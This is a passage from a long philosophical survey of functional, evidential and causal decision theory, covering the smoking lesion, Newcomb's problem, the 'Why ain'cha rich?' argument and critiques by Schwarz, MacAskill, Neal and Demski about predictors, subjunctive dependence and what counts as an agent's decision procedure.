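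Two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so an evidentialist with no other evidence values shooting at about −16.7 and does not shoot. If she instead kept the chance of the lesion at 20%, shooting would be worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

Levinstein and Soares say that the story leaves out how the lesion and the agent's reasoning together produce the act. In one way of filling it in, everyone is born with either a routine that favours shooting or one that favours holding fire, and the lesion makes the first more likely. The routine sometimes acts automatically and otherwise does whatever FDT recommends. They leave the proportions open. The following numbers for 1,000 people fit Joyce's frequencies if FDT recommends holding fire:

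| | With the lesion | Without the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot automatically | 160 | 80 |
| Hold fire automatically | 20 | 640 |
| Do what the procedure returns | 20 | 80 |

If the procedure returns "hold fire", the population's total payoff is 160 × (−30) + 80 × 10 = −4,000. If it returns "shoot", the 100 people in the last row add 20 × (−30) + 80 × 10 = 200, raising the total to −3,800. The population does better with "shoot", even though the 340 people who then shoot average about −11.2 and everyone else gets 0. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that those who shoot may do worse on average, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Here, that factor is the 240 people who would have shot anyway.

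This is a good reason to average over procedures, since only the last row depends on what anyone concludes. An evidentialist who knew that she was in that row would shoot too. But one who didn't know would take shooting as a sign that she was acting automatically. She would object that the defender of FDT chose this average by assuming that only what depends on the agent's conclusion matters.

Schwarz thinks every "Why ain'cha rich?" argument has this difficulty. Comparing people's winnings tells us about their choices only if they faced the same choice, and the theories differ on when two choices are the same. Ahmed compares people who had the same information when they chose. Schwarz, a causalist, compares people for whom everything outside their control was the same, including the contents of box B. Defenders of FDT use the broadest standard, treating two people at transparent boxes as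 facing the same kind of problem even if one sees $1,000,000 and the other sees an empty box. Schwarz thinks none of them can justify their standard without assuming their own theory.

He gives a simple example of how a comparison can mislead. Everyone who flies first class is rich, and most people in economy are poorer, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket to become rich.

He also discusses a bet devised by Frank Arntzenius, in which the averages count against the evidentialist. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If she knows it will win, the Red Sox pay more, and if she knows it will lose, they cost less. An evidentialist therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average. A causalist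 bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents. (A follower of FDT would join her, since her procedure's output affects what the predictor says but not who wins.)

Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over an inappropriate population of acts. According to Schwarz, Ahmed's reason for the second objection is that we should consider only what the agent can foresee from her evidence. Once the predictor has told her that she will win, she can foresee that a bet on the Red Sox will pay more. Schwarz replies that this amounts to judging a theory by whether it agrees with EDT. So evidentialists need to defend their choice of population, just as anyone who averages over procedures needs to defend that choice.

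### What the agent can settle by deliberating

Another defence of the distinction doesn't rely on averages. An agent's deliberation determines what her decision procedure returns, and therefore what any twin or accurate model of her returns, but not which genes she has. If she should evaluate her options by what would follow from each conclusion she might reach, she should let the prediction vary with her choice and hold her genes fixed.

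A commenter in the forum thread *hypothetical paradoxes* gives a version of this argument and adds that ignoring the distinction has an odd consequence. If everyone with the gene smoked and every follower of EDT refrained, we could eliminate the gene from a population by teaching everyone EDT.

An evidentialist may reply that in a deterministic world, the agent settles far more than this. Suppose that the state of her brain on Monday guarantees what she will do on Friday. Most philosophers who accept determinism believe that she can still choose freely on Friday. If they are right, then by refraining from smoking she settles that Monday's state was one that leads to refraining. She does not change the past, because Monday's state was always of that kind, but in the same sense she never changes the future either. If the lesion were a perfect sign of smoking, she would likewise settle whether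 she had it by choosing whether to smoke.

The defender of FDT must then say that the prediction would have been different if the function had returned something else, whereas the lesion would not. This repeats the claim that the prediction depends on the decision procedure and the lesion doesn't. Causal decision theorists object for a different reason. They accept that deliberation determines the act but deny that it determines a prediction made yesterday.

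Someone drawn to both sides might try a test that assumes neither theory. Suppose that an agent can practise Newcomb's problem with play money as often as she likes. She tries reaching for one box and grabbing the second at the last moment, or choosing according to the number of letters in a sentence, and the predictor is right every time. When she then plays for real money, she may well feel that she can decide whether box B is full.

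Similarly, suppose she could live many practice lives in a world where half of all people have the lesion, and she refrains from smoking in a thousand of them in a row. If she never has the lesion in those lives, her choice seems to control whether she has it, despite the 50% rate, and refraining no longer looks foolish. If she has it in about half of them, the correlation has disappeared, and she may as well smoke.

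This test gives a reason to distinguish predictors from lesions, because we expect the correlation with a good enough predictor to survive such experiments and the correlation with a lesion to break down. It also suggests that what matters is whether a correlation holds however the agent decides. But the test is only a rough guide, because a realistic predictor might be reliable only when people are choosing seriously for real money, and might fail when they experiment, even though its forecast depends on how they reason.

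Someone can accept much of this and still not settle on a theory. Cooperating with an exact copy of oneself can seem obviously right, because the copy cannot act differently. EDT then seems attractive, since it values each act at the payoff one should expect after performing it. Yet paying in XOR blackmail still seems like a mistake. A person with these reactions may also doubt that it matters much which act we call "rational", once everyone agrees about what each disposition leads to.

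### The causalist's case for treating them alike

Causalists think that the argument for smoking, which FDT accepts, already settles Newcomb's problem:

1. In both problems, something that the agent can no longer affect has determined whether she will get the million.
2. Whatever it has determined, smoking or taking the second box gives her another $1,000.
3. This is why she should smoke.
4. It is therefore also why she should take both boxes.

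Schwarz says that practical rationality is about "making the best of the hands you were dealt". Two-boxers usually choose between $1,000 and nothing and take the $1,000, while one-boxers usually choose between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 and take the $1,000,000. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow gives a causalist answer to "Why ain'cha rich?" on which the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. On a simple reading of this standard, a smoker and a two-boxer each create $1,000.

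Yudkowsky and Soares reject step 3. In their view, an FDT agent smokes because cancer doesn't depend on her procedure, and this reason doesn't apply to the boxes. They argue that step 2 assumes the causalist's way of imagining alternatives, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Each theory has its own version of the claim that one act is better "whatever happens". Taking one box is better if we hold fixed how reliably the prediction matches the procedure, and refraining from smoking is better if we compare acts by conditioning.

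In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz disputes this account of what the causalist imagines. When she considers taking one box, he says, she imagines that her procedure returned "one box" and that the predictor got it wrong, as a predictor who is right 99% of the time sometimes does. He adds that if box B is in fact empty, it is natural to say that she would get nothing if she took only that box. He allows that when the predictor is highly reliable, another reading becomes available on which she would have found the box full, but he finds no argument in Yudkowsky and Soares for preferring it.

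Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. He objects most strongly to FDT's advice in cases where the relevant facts are already settled. Suppose a blackmailer can ruin anyone who doesn't pay $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well and rarely threatens those who would refuse. Schwarz thinks someone who has been threatened should obviously pay, and that it is irrelevant how rarely people who would refuse are threatened. He concedes that he can't prove this from premises a defender of FDT would accept.

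The example requires an extremely accurate blackmailer. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, a follower of FDT refuses only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse.

Another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, concerns dependence itself. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having them. A causal decision theorist in the same position would not have children and would live a better life.

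One commenter answers that the father's choice must have been different, because the argument gives the son a reason to have children that it doesn't give the father. The two choices would therefore not depend on the same output. Schwarz replies that he stipulated only that the son has reason to believe the choices were the same. He thinks a proper application of FDT might show that he is wrong, but he has not seen one.

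Yudkowsky and Soares claim that, as far as they can tell, FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem. A problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in it. Schwarz objects that the two sides understand "depends" differently. A causalist would say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the payoff also depends on what is in box B. On a strict reading, the definition also excludes the smoking lesion, because whether the agent lives depends on her lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no precise definition of fairness.

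Schwarz grants that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in our world if they followed FDT, but he would rather build a causal decision theorist who cares about other people. If each twin in the prisoner's dilemma cared as much about the other's sentence as about her own, both would stay silent without any new decision theory. Concern for others explains why cooperation seems sensible in ordinary life, but it gives two selfish twins no reason to stay silent, and he thinks it is rational for them to confess.

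Neal gives causalists a different explanation of why taking one box can seem compelling. He argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious, a person deciding about the boxes can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. Her choice might then cause the predictor to fill the box, so even CDT recommends taking one box. On this view, the correlation matters when it may be causal. But the simulated person has this reason to take one box only if she cares about what the real one receives, and Neal's argument doesn't extend to a prisoner's dilemma between selfish twins who both really exist.

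Huw Price has questioned whether the two kinds of correlation differ. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, he argued in 1992 that an agent who believes the contents of the box depend evidentially on her choice must also believe they depend on it causally. If so, the causalist's premise that her choice does not causally affect the contents would be false in any genuine Newcomb problem, and FDT would not need a separate kind of dependence to explain why.

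### Whether the diagram assumes the answer

The last objection is that the argument for FDT is circular. FDT's verdicts follow from a diagram of what depends on the agent's procedure, and nobody has a general method for working out this diagram from evidence. If Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from the procedure to the prediction but not to the cancer because they already think that people should take one box and smoke, then these verdicts are no evidence for FDT.

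Schwarz's review suggests that the gap in the theory is larger. In mathematics, supposing something false lets one derive anything. If we reasoned that way from the supposition that a function returns something it doesn't, we would conclude both that box B is empty and that it contains a million. He also asks what else stays the same under the supposition. If FDT recommends one act in one problem and a different act in another, it is unclear whether changing the first recommendation would leave the second in place. Whoever draws the diagram simply stipulates the answers to such questions.

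Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT also takes its causal diagram as given. This is true, and causalists are not always careful about their diagrams either. Sjölander complains that decision theorists tend to use causal diagrams as informal aids rather than mathematical objects, and quotes Joyce, who says he is "convinced" that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem but gives no formal motivation for this.

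But the comparison gives FDT only limited support, because researchers can test a causal diagram by experiment without taking a view on whether people ought to smoke, while no one has a general test for FDT's diagrams.

Experiments can still give some of the arrows independent support. Suppose that a researcher teaches randomly chosen people to reason in a way that favours taking one box, and the predictor then fills the box for them more often. This would show that the prediction depends on how people reason, whatever she thinks they should do. If she instead taught people to reason their way out of smoking, their rate of lesions would stay the same. The training changes which function people run, not what any function returns, but the difference between the two results would still be a good reason to draw the two diagrams differently. This is the contract test applied to a population, and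 it likewise can't detect a dependence that no earlier event could influence.

The circularity is more troubling when the description of a case allows several diagrams. In the problem about the button that kills psychopaths, Levinstein and Soares prefer the diagram that leads the agent to refrain, as most people think she should, though they allow another. In Murder Lesion, they reject the obvious diagram, which has an arrow from the lesion to the procedure's output, and say that the correct answer depends on how the story is filled in. Both choices are reasonable, but a critic who doesn't already accept FDT can't use either case to test it until someone identifies the correct diagram without relying on the verdict.

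## How sharp the distinction is for real agents

Most of the cases so far are clear. A simulation of the agent depends on what her decision procedure returns, and a lesion in her arteries doesn't. But people usually predict each other from accents, habits, reputations and past behaviour, and it is harder to say whether these predictions depend on the decision procedure of the person being predicted. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) argues that FDT gives the wrong advice about some of these predictions and no definite advice about others.

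### Predictions from traits

MacAskill points out that the predictor in Newcomb's problem can do better than chance without running anything like the agent's decision procedure. The predictor might rely only on the agent's nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He might instead know how she behaved in the past, or he might have painted the transparent box green because green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave it behind. Doing better than chance is enough to create a Newcomb problem, and MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people don't involve running anything like their decision procedure.

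Nationality, like eye colour or the lesion, doesn't depend on what the agent's procedure returns, so a follower of FDT takes both boxes when the prediction is based on nationality. An evidentialist who regards her act as a sign of the prediction takes one. MacAskill objects that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was simulating anyone. A defender of FDT could insist that the prediction does depend on the agent's procedure, but MacAskill calls FDT "a promissory note" until someone explains how to tell whether it does.

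Several replies accept that a follower of FDT takes both boxes and deny that this is a fault. A commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* says the agent should ask whether the predictor uses features she can control by deciding. If the predictor rewards people for being Scottish, she can't earn the reward by leaving $1,000 behind. On this view, a simulation matters only because it is a realistic way of making the prediction depend on the decision.

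Abram Demski, who has worked on theories closely related to FDT, separates evidential Newcomb problems, where the act is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, where the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is functional without being evidential, so we should expect some problems to be evidential without being functional. Demski still shares some of MacAskill's unease and thinks that existing versions of the theory too often recommend taking both boxes.

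MacAskill's example also needs a further condition to separate EDT from FDT. As another commenter observes, if an Englishwoman knows that the predictor never fills the box for the English, taking one box would not be evidence that it is full, so EDT, like FDT, recommends taking both. The two theories disagree only if she knows less than this about how the predictor works.

### How well a predictor can do with categories

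Neal calculates how accurate such a predictor could be. The predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts, such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course, and how tall they are. He needs to know how common each category is and how many of its members take one box. One of Neal's examples has two categories:

| | Share of the population | Proportion who take one box |
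|---|---|---|
| Category A | 80% | 5% |
| Category B | 20% | 55% |

Out of 1,000 people, 150 take one box, and 110 of those 150 are in category B. If the predictor expects one box from everyone in category B and both boxes from everyone in category A, he correctly predicts 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. If he also expects one box from a random 13.9% of the people in category A, he correctly predicts 77% of each group. In another example, with three categories, his best accuracy is about 71%.

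These accuracies are far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT begin to disagree. At 70% accuracy, an evidentialist values taking one box at $700,000 and taking both at $301,000.

The predictor can't learn how people choose by asking them, because they may behave differently when the money is real. Neal therefore imagines the predictor deceiving a sample of people. The predictor claims a certain accuracy, bribes witnesses to support the claim, and records what people do. If the results don't allow that accuracy, he tries other figures until the accuracy he claims matches what the results allow.

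Neal also describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their answers to earlier questions. No such program existed. The stakes were only about a dollar, and 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, because they fitted the rule to the same 40 people.

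Whether EDT recommends one box against such a predictor depends on what the participant knows. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends both boxes. If she doesn't know her category, or knows it but knows of no relevant difference between it and the others, the predictor's overall accuracy applies to her. Neal finds ignorance of her category plausible when the categories involve brain volume or gene variants. She may still doubt that the statistics cover her, because she has thought of an unusual argument, and Neal concedes that such private knowledge is the biggest obstacle to staging a real Newcomb problem.

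Neal argues for taking both boxes by imagining a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library loans, restaurant orders or bowling scores. In each case the participant gains $1,000 by taking the second box, so Neal concludes that she should take it even if she doesn't know how the predictor works.

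A follower of FDT can agree about church membership and bowling scores. But the predictor's statistics also record what other people chose, and some of those people may have used her decision procedure. Demski raises this possibility about MacAskill's Scots. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this has something to do with why the agent, who is one of them, takes both boxes. If she took one box instead, the others who read it might do so too. Demski adds that a change in the choices of 10% of Scots may not be enough to alter the prediction.

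The Scots who decide as the agent does usually won't determine what the majority chooses, but with these payoffs a small chance that they will is enough to favor taking one box. Suppose, for example, that the predictor expects every Scot to do what most Scots did, and that 10% of Scots decide as the agent does. She has no idea how the other 90% chose, so she considers every proportion equally likely. Her group can determine the majority only if between 44.4% and 55.6% of the others took one box. The probability of this is about 11%, so the expected payoff of taking one box is about $110,000 higher. On the same assumptions about the predictor and the other Scots, she should take one box if more than about one Scot in a thousand decides as she does.

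A follower of FDT therefore can't conclude that she should take both boxes merely because the predictor relies on nationality. She also needs to know where his figures came from and how many of the people counted in them share her procedure. If she knew that 90% of the rest of the Scots had taken one box, the choices of the 10% who share her procedure wouldn't change the prediction, and she would take both.

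### The same prediction for everyone

In Neal's *impersonal* Newcomb problem, the predictor fills box B for everyone if most people in the population would take one box, and for no one otherwise. Participants might know, for example, that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which.

Suppose a participant considers the two proportions equally likely and thinks she is typical. If she takes one box, the probability that 80% of people do so is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. An evidentialist therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000.

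The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument doesn't support taking one box here, because everyone in the population finds the same thing in box B, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The one-boxers still expect to be rich and the two-boxers expect to be poor. Neal explains that each person takes their own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

A follower of FDT has to ask how many people share her procedure. If everyone does, the problem is like the twins' game with a whole population of twins, and they all get $1,000,000 if the procedure returns "one box". If nobody else does, she should take both boxes. If the population splits 80% to 20%, her procedure determines the majority choice only if at least 30% of the population runs it. She should take one box if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that her procedure determines the majority choice.

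Neal thinks the prisoner's dilemma is more like this problem than like the standard one. In his version, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Each can cancel that payment and send herself $1,000 instead. Sue's choice may be some evidence about Alice's, but it is equally good evidence about the choice of any other embezzler of the same type.

An evidentialist in Alice's position leaves the payment in place if doing so makes Sue more than 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate. A follower of FDT uses the same threshold but counts only the part of the increase that comes from Sue running the same decision procedure. Alice cannot tell how large that part is just from knowing what type of person Sue is.

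### From lesion to predictor

MacAskill also argues that FDT's recommendation must change abruptly at some arbitrary point. He imagines a physical process, S, that, like the lesion, both inclines people to take one box and puts money in box B. If S does this directly, FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose S affects the box through a person, who examines S, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and fills box B for that reason. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to recommend taking one box in this case, since someone has made a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that adding a person to the process should matter so much.

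The person in the middle might barely understand what she is doing, or S could become steadily more complicated until it resembled a predictor. MacAskill argues that at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from taking both boxes to taking one.

The commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that adding a person need not change anything. If S still comes before the decision and doesn't depend on it, FDT still recommends both boxes. Whether the person makes a difference depends on how she gets from S to a forecast. If she uses a chart showing that 90% of people with S take one box, she isn't computing anything that the agent computes. If she knows which beliefs and desires S produces and works out what someone with the agent's way of thinking would conclude from them, her forecast depends on the agent's procedure.

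Some people also do a little of both. On these cases, the same commenter points out that sudden changes in what one should do are common. A traveller comparing two hotels may switch when the price of one rises by a penny. Demski adds that a causal decision theorist who is unsure which of two causal structures she faces will also switch choices at some exact probability.

These comparisons are fair if the value of taking one box changes gradually, as the price of a hotel does. It does so in the following mixed case, which is only an illustration. With probability *w*, the predictor fills box B according to an accurate simulation of the agent. Otherwise he fills it according to a trait. Let *g* be the probability that she has the favourable trait if she takes one box, minus the probability that she has it if she takes both. The advantage of taking one box is then:

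- For a follower of FDT: *w* × $1,000,000 − $1,000
- For a follower of EDT: (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *g*) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If *g* is 0.4, as it is with a category predictor who is right 70% of the time, the figures are:

| *w* | Advantage of one box under FDT | Advantage of one box under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 | $399,000 |
| 0.0005 | −$500 | $399,300 |
| 0.001 | $0 | $399,600 |
| 0.01 | $9,000 | $405,000 |
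| 0.5 | $499,000 | $699,000 |
| 1 | $999,000 | $999,000 |

The two theories recommend different acts only when *w* is below 0.001. A follower of FDT changes her choice at that point, but she loses almost nothing if she chooses wrongly near it.

In this example, *w* is an ordinary probability, because the agent doesn't know which of two possible mechanisms the predictor used. In MacAskill's sequence, though, she might know everything about S. If each version of S either computes her procedure or doesn't, then *w* is 0 up to some version and 1 from the next one on. The advantage of taking one box would jump from −$1,000 to $999,000 because of a trivial difference between those two versions. To avoid this, a defender of FDT has to say that dependence comes in degrees and explain how to measure them.

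Correlation can't measure how far something depends on the agent's decision procedure. Suppose the agent asked how likely the box is to be full, given that her procedure returns "one box". If a gene affected which procedure people had, the procedure's output would be evidence about the gene, and she would be reasoning much as an evidentialist does. She could try counting only correlations with other computations, since a gene doesn't compute anything. But a machine might scan people for a lesion that makes them likely to smoke, and harm the health of anyone who had it. The machine's output is computed and correlates with smoking, so under this rule she would still give up smoking.

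### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

The calculators that Yudkowsky and Soares use to explain subjunctive dependence raise another difficulty, because whether two calculators run the same algorithm can depend on what their symbols mean. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

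MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator is running. It is a physical process, and the answer depends on how we interpret its display. He draws the same conclusion about a predictor's simulation. If we interpret it as running the agent's algorithm, she should take one box, and if we interpret it as running a different one, she should take both.

One commenter answers with the example of a simulation that gives its output in French, returning "deux boîtes" whenever the agent returns "two boxes". The two are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns the behaviour of one into the behaviour of the other. Whether or not we call them the same algorithm, the agent can see that "one box" with "une boîte" pays better than "two boxes" with "deux boîtes". The simulation may also run faster than she does and use more power, but those differences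 don't affect what is in the box.

This deals with the calculators, but MacAskill has a harder example. Most accounts of computation allow many ways of matching physical states to steps in a computation, so a single process may be running many algorithms. One of these ways might happen to match part of the US economy to the agent's procedure. Supposing that her procedure returned a different output would then mean supposing that the economy was different too, and the economy is plainly irrelevant to her choice of boxes.

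Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude such matches and considers this one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He thinks other people need the same account. For example, anyone who believes that an animal's suffering depends on what its brain computes needs to know what it computes. He also suggests that the dependencies may be partly subjective, as Bayesians think the probabilities in a decision problem are, although he admits that less indeterminacy is better.

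A pragmatic version of FDT avoids the question of whether two algorithms are the same. The agent starts with what CDT recommends, then looks for useful translations between her choices and the behaviour of some other process. In Newcomb's problem, a translation only has to match her taking one box with a prediction of one box, and her taking both with a prediction of both. She acts on a translation if she has good reason to trust it, and otherwise follows CDT. She ignores the economy because no one knows of a translation between her choices and its behaviour that she could benefit from.

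This agent takes both boxes if the predictor bases his prediction on her nationality, which is fixed. She does the same if he uses a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time, because she has no reason to think that the gene would change with her decision. If the predictor is a perceptive person relying on instinct, she would like him to know that she will take just one box only if he is perceptive enough to tell whether she will. That is hard to convey, so she usually takes both and he usually foresees it.

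If the predictor fully simulates the agent, she takes one box. But if she is clever enough to tell whether she is the simulation, she takes one box when she is and both when she isn't. Her choice therefore changes more than once as first the predictor and then the agent become more capable. On the pragmatic view, these changes are correct because what she can gain from the predictor changes too.

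The pragmatic version still needs a reason to exclude the gene. If every carrier took both boxes and everyone else took one box, a perfect translation would connect the gene with the act, just as a perfect translation connects the lesion with smoking in the model that Yudkowsky and Soares give the evidentialist. The agent sets this translation aside because the gene would stay the same if she decided differently, but the translation was supposed to replace that claim about dependence.

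She could do somewhat better by requiring the translation to hold across many problems. Suppose the transparent box contained $2,000,000 instead of $1,000. Her procedure would return "both boxes", and a simulation of her would too, but her nationality and genes would not change. A scheme for matching her procedure to the economy would also fail unless someone devised a new scheme for each problem.

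On this account, *w* is roughly how closely a process tracks the agent's procedure when her circumstances change, though its value depends on which changes we consider. A close friend might predict her response to any change in the payoffs but not what she does when she is tired.

The *mechanised causal graphs* that MacDermott and colleagues use to classify decision theories can represent some of these differences. Besides nodes for variables such as the agent's act, these graphs have nodes for the mechanisms that determine the variables, including the rule by which the agent chooses. We can draw arrows from nationality to both her rule and the prediction, or instead draw an arrow from her rule to the prediction. We still have to decide which arrows belong in the graph and what counts as part of a person's rule.

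### What belongs to a person's procedure

A computer program's decision procedure is easier to specify than a person's. Neal points out that a predictor could copy an AI system running on an ordinary digital computer, along with its artificial surroundings, and find out exactly what it would choose. A human choice may depend on which memory happens to surface or on whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal suspects that even a very detailed simulation of a person would sometimes choose differently from the original.

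It is also unclear which parts of a person make up her decision procedure. Desires, and perhaps moods, seem to be inputs to the procedure. But Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the smoking lesion gives different procedures to people with different tastes. Sjölander separates the agent's decision theory from her model of the situation, and allows age, sex and education to influence both.

The choice of boundary makes no difference to the smoking lesion, because nobody would count damage to the arteries as part of how a person thinks. It does matter for King Solomon, whose sneaky bearing provokes revolts. If he has that bearing because he is the kind of man who would send for someone else's wife, it depends on how he decides, and a follower of FDT in his place might leave her alone. If it is only a habit he acquired as a boy, a follower of FDT would send for her.

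The boundary also matters in the case of the predictor who painted the transparent box green. The same agent's fondness for green could be described either as an impulse that may overpower her reasoning or as one of the desires that her decision procedure weighs. If it is an impulse, the predictor has forecast the impulse and would have made the same forecast whatever her reasoning concluded, so she should take both boxes if she can choose at all. If it is a desire that her procedure weighs, he has forecast the result of the weighing. A different result would have led him to a different forecast, so she should take only box B.

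Habits raise a similar question when the predictor knows how she chose in the past. If her procedure is a settled way of deciding that includes her habits, it also produced those earlier choices. Supposing that it returns something different today might then mean supposing that she chose differently before. If her procedure is only today's reasoning, the supposition leaves her earlier choices unchanged.

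An agent's upbringing helps to form the way she decides, but she would have had the same childhood whatever her procedure returned. If a predictor goes by upbringing, the behaviour of other people who grew up as she did can still depend on her procedure.

The remaining question is how much two people's ways of deciding can differ before they count as different procedures. Suppose the predictor expects each person to do what most earlier participants in the same mood did, and the agent feels cautious. We could describe her procedure broadly, as the way cautious people decide about the boxes. All the earlier cautious participants then ran it, so box B is full if it returns "one box" and empty if it returns "both boxes", and taking one box is better by $999,000. If we instead describe it narrowly, to include her memories and the exact course of her thoughts, none of the earlier participants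 ran it, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

A follower of FDT who is unsure which description is right could give each a probability, as Levinstein and Soares recommend for competing diagrams. When box B may contain a thousand times as much as the transparent box, she would take one box if she gave the broad description a probability above 0.1%, so doubts about the boundary usually lead her to the evidentialist's choice. More even stakes raise this threshold and make the choice harder to settle. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, where box A held 20 points and box B might hold 250, she would need a probability above 8%.

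This solution assumes that one of the descriptions is correct and that she doesn't know which. If MacAskill is right that only our interpretation determines which algorithm a system runs, there may be no correct description for her to be unsure about. She would then have to choose a boundary before applying the theory, and in a case like this one that choice would determine which boxes she took.
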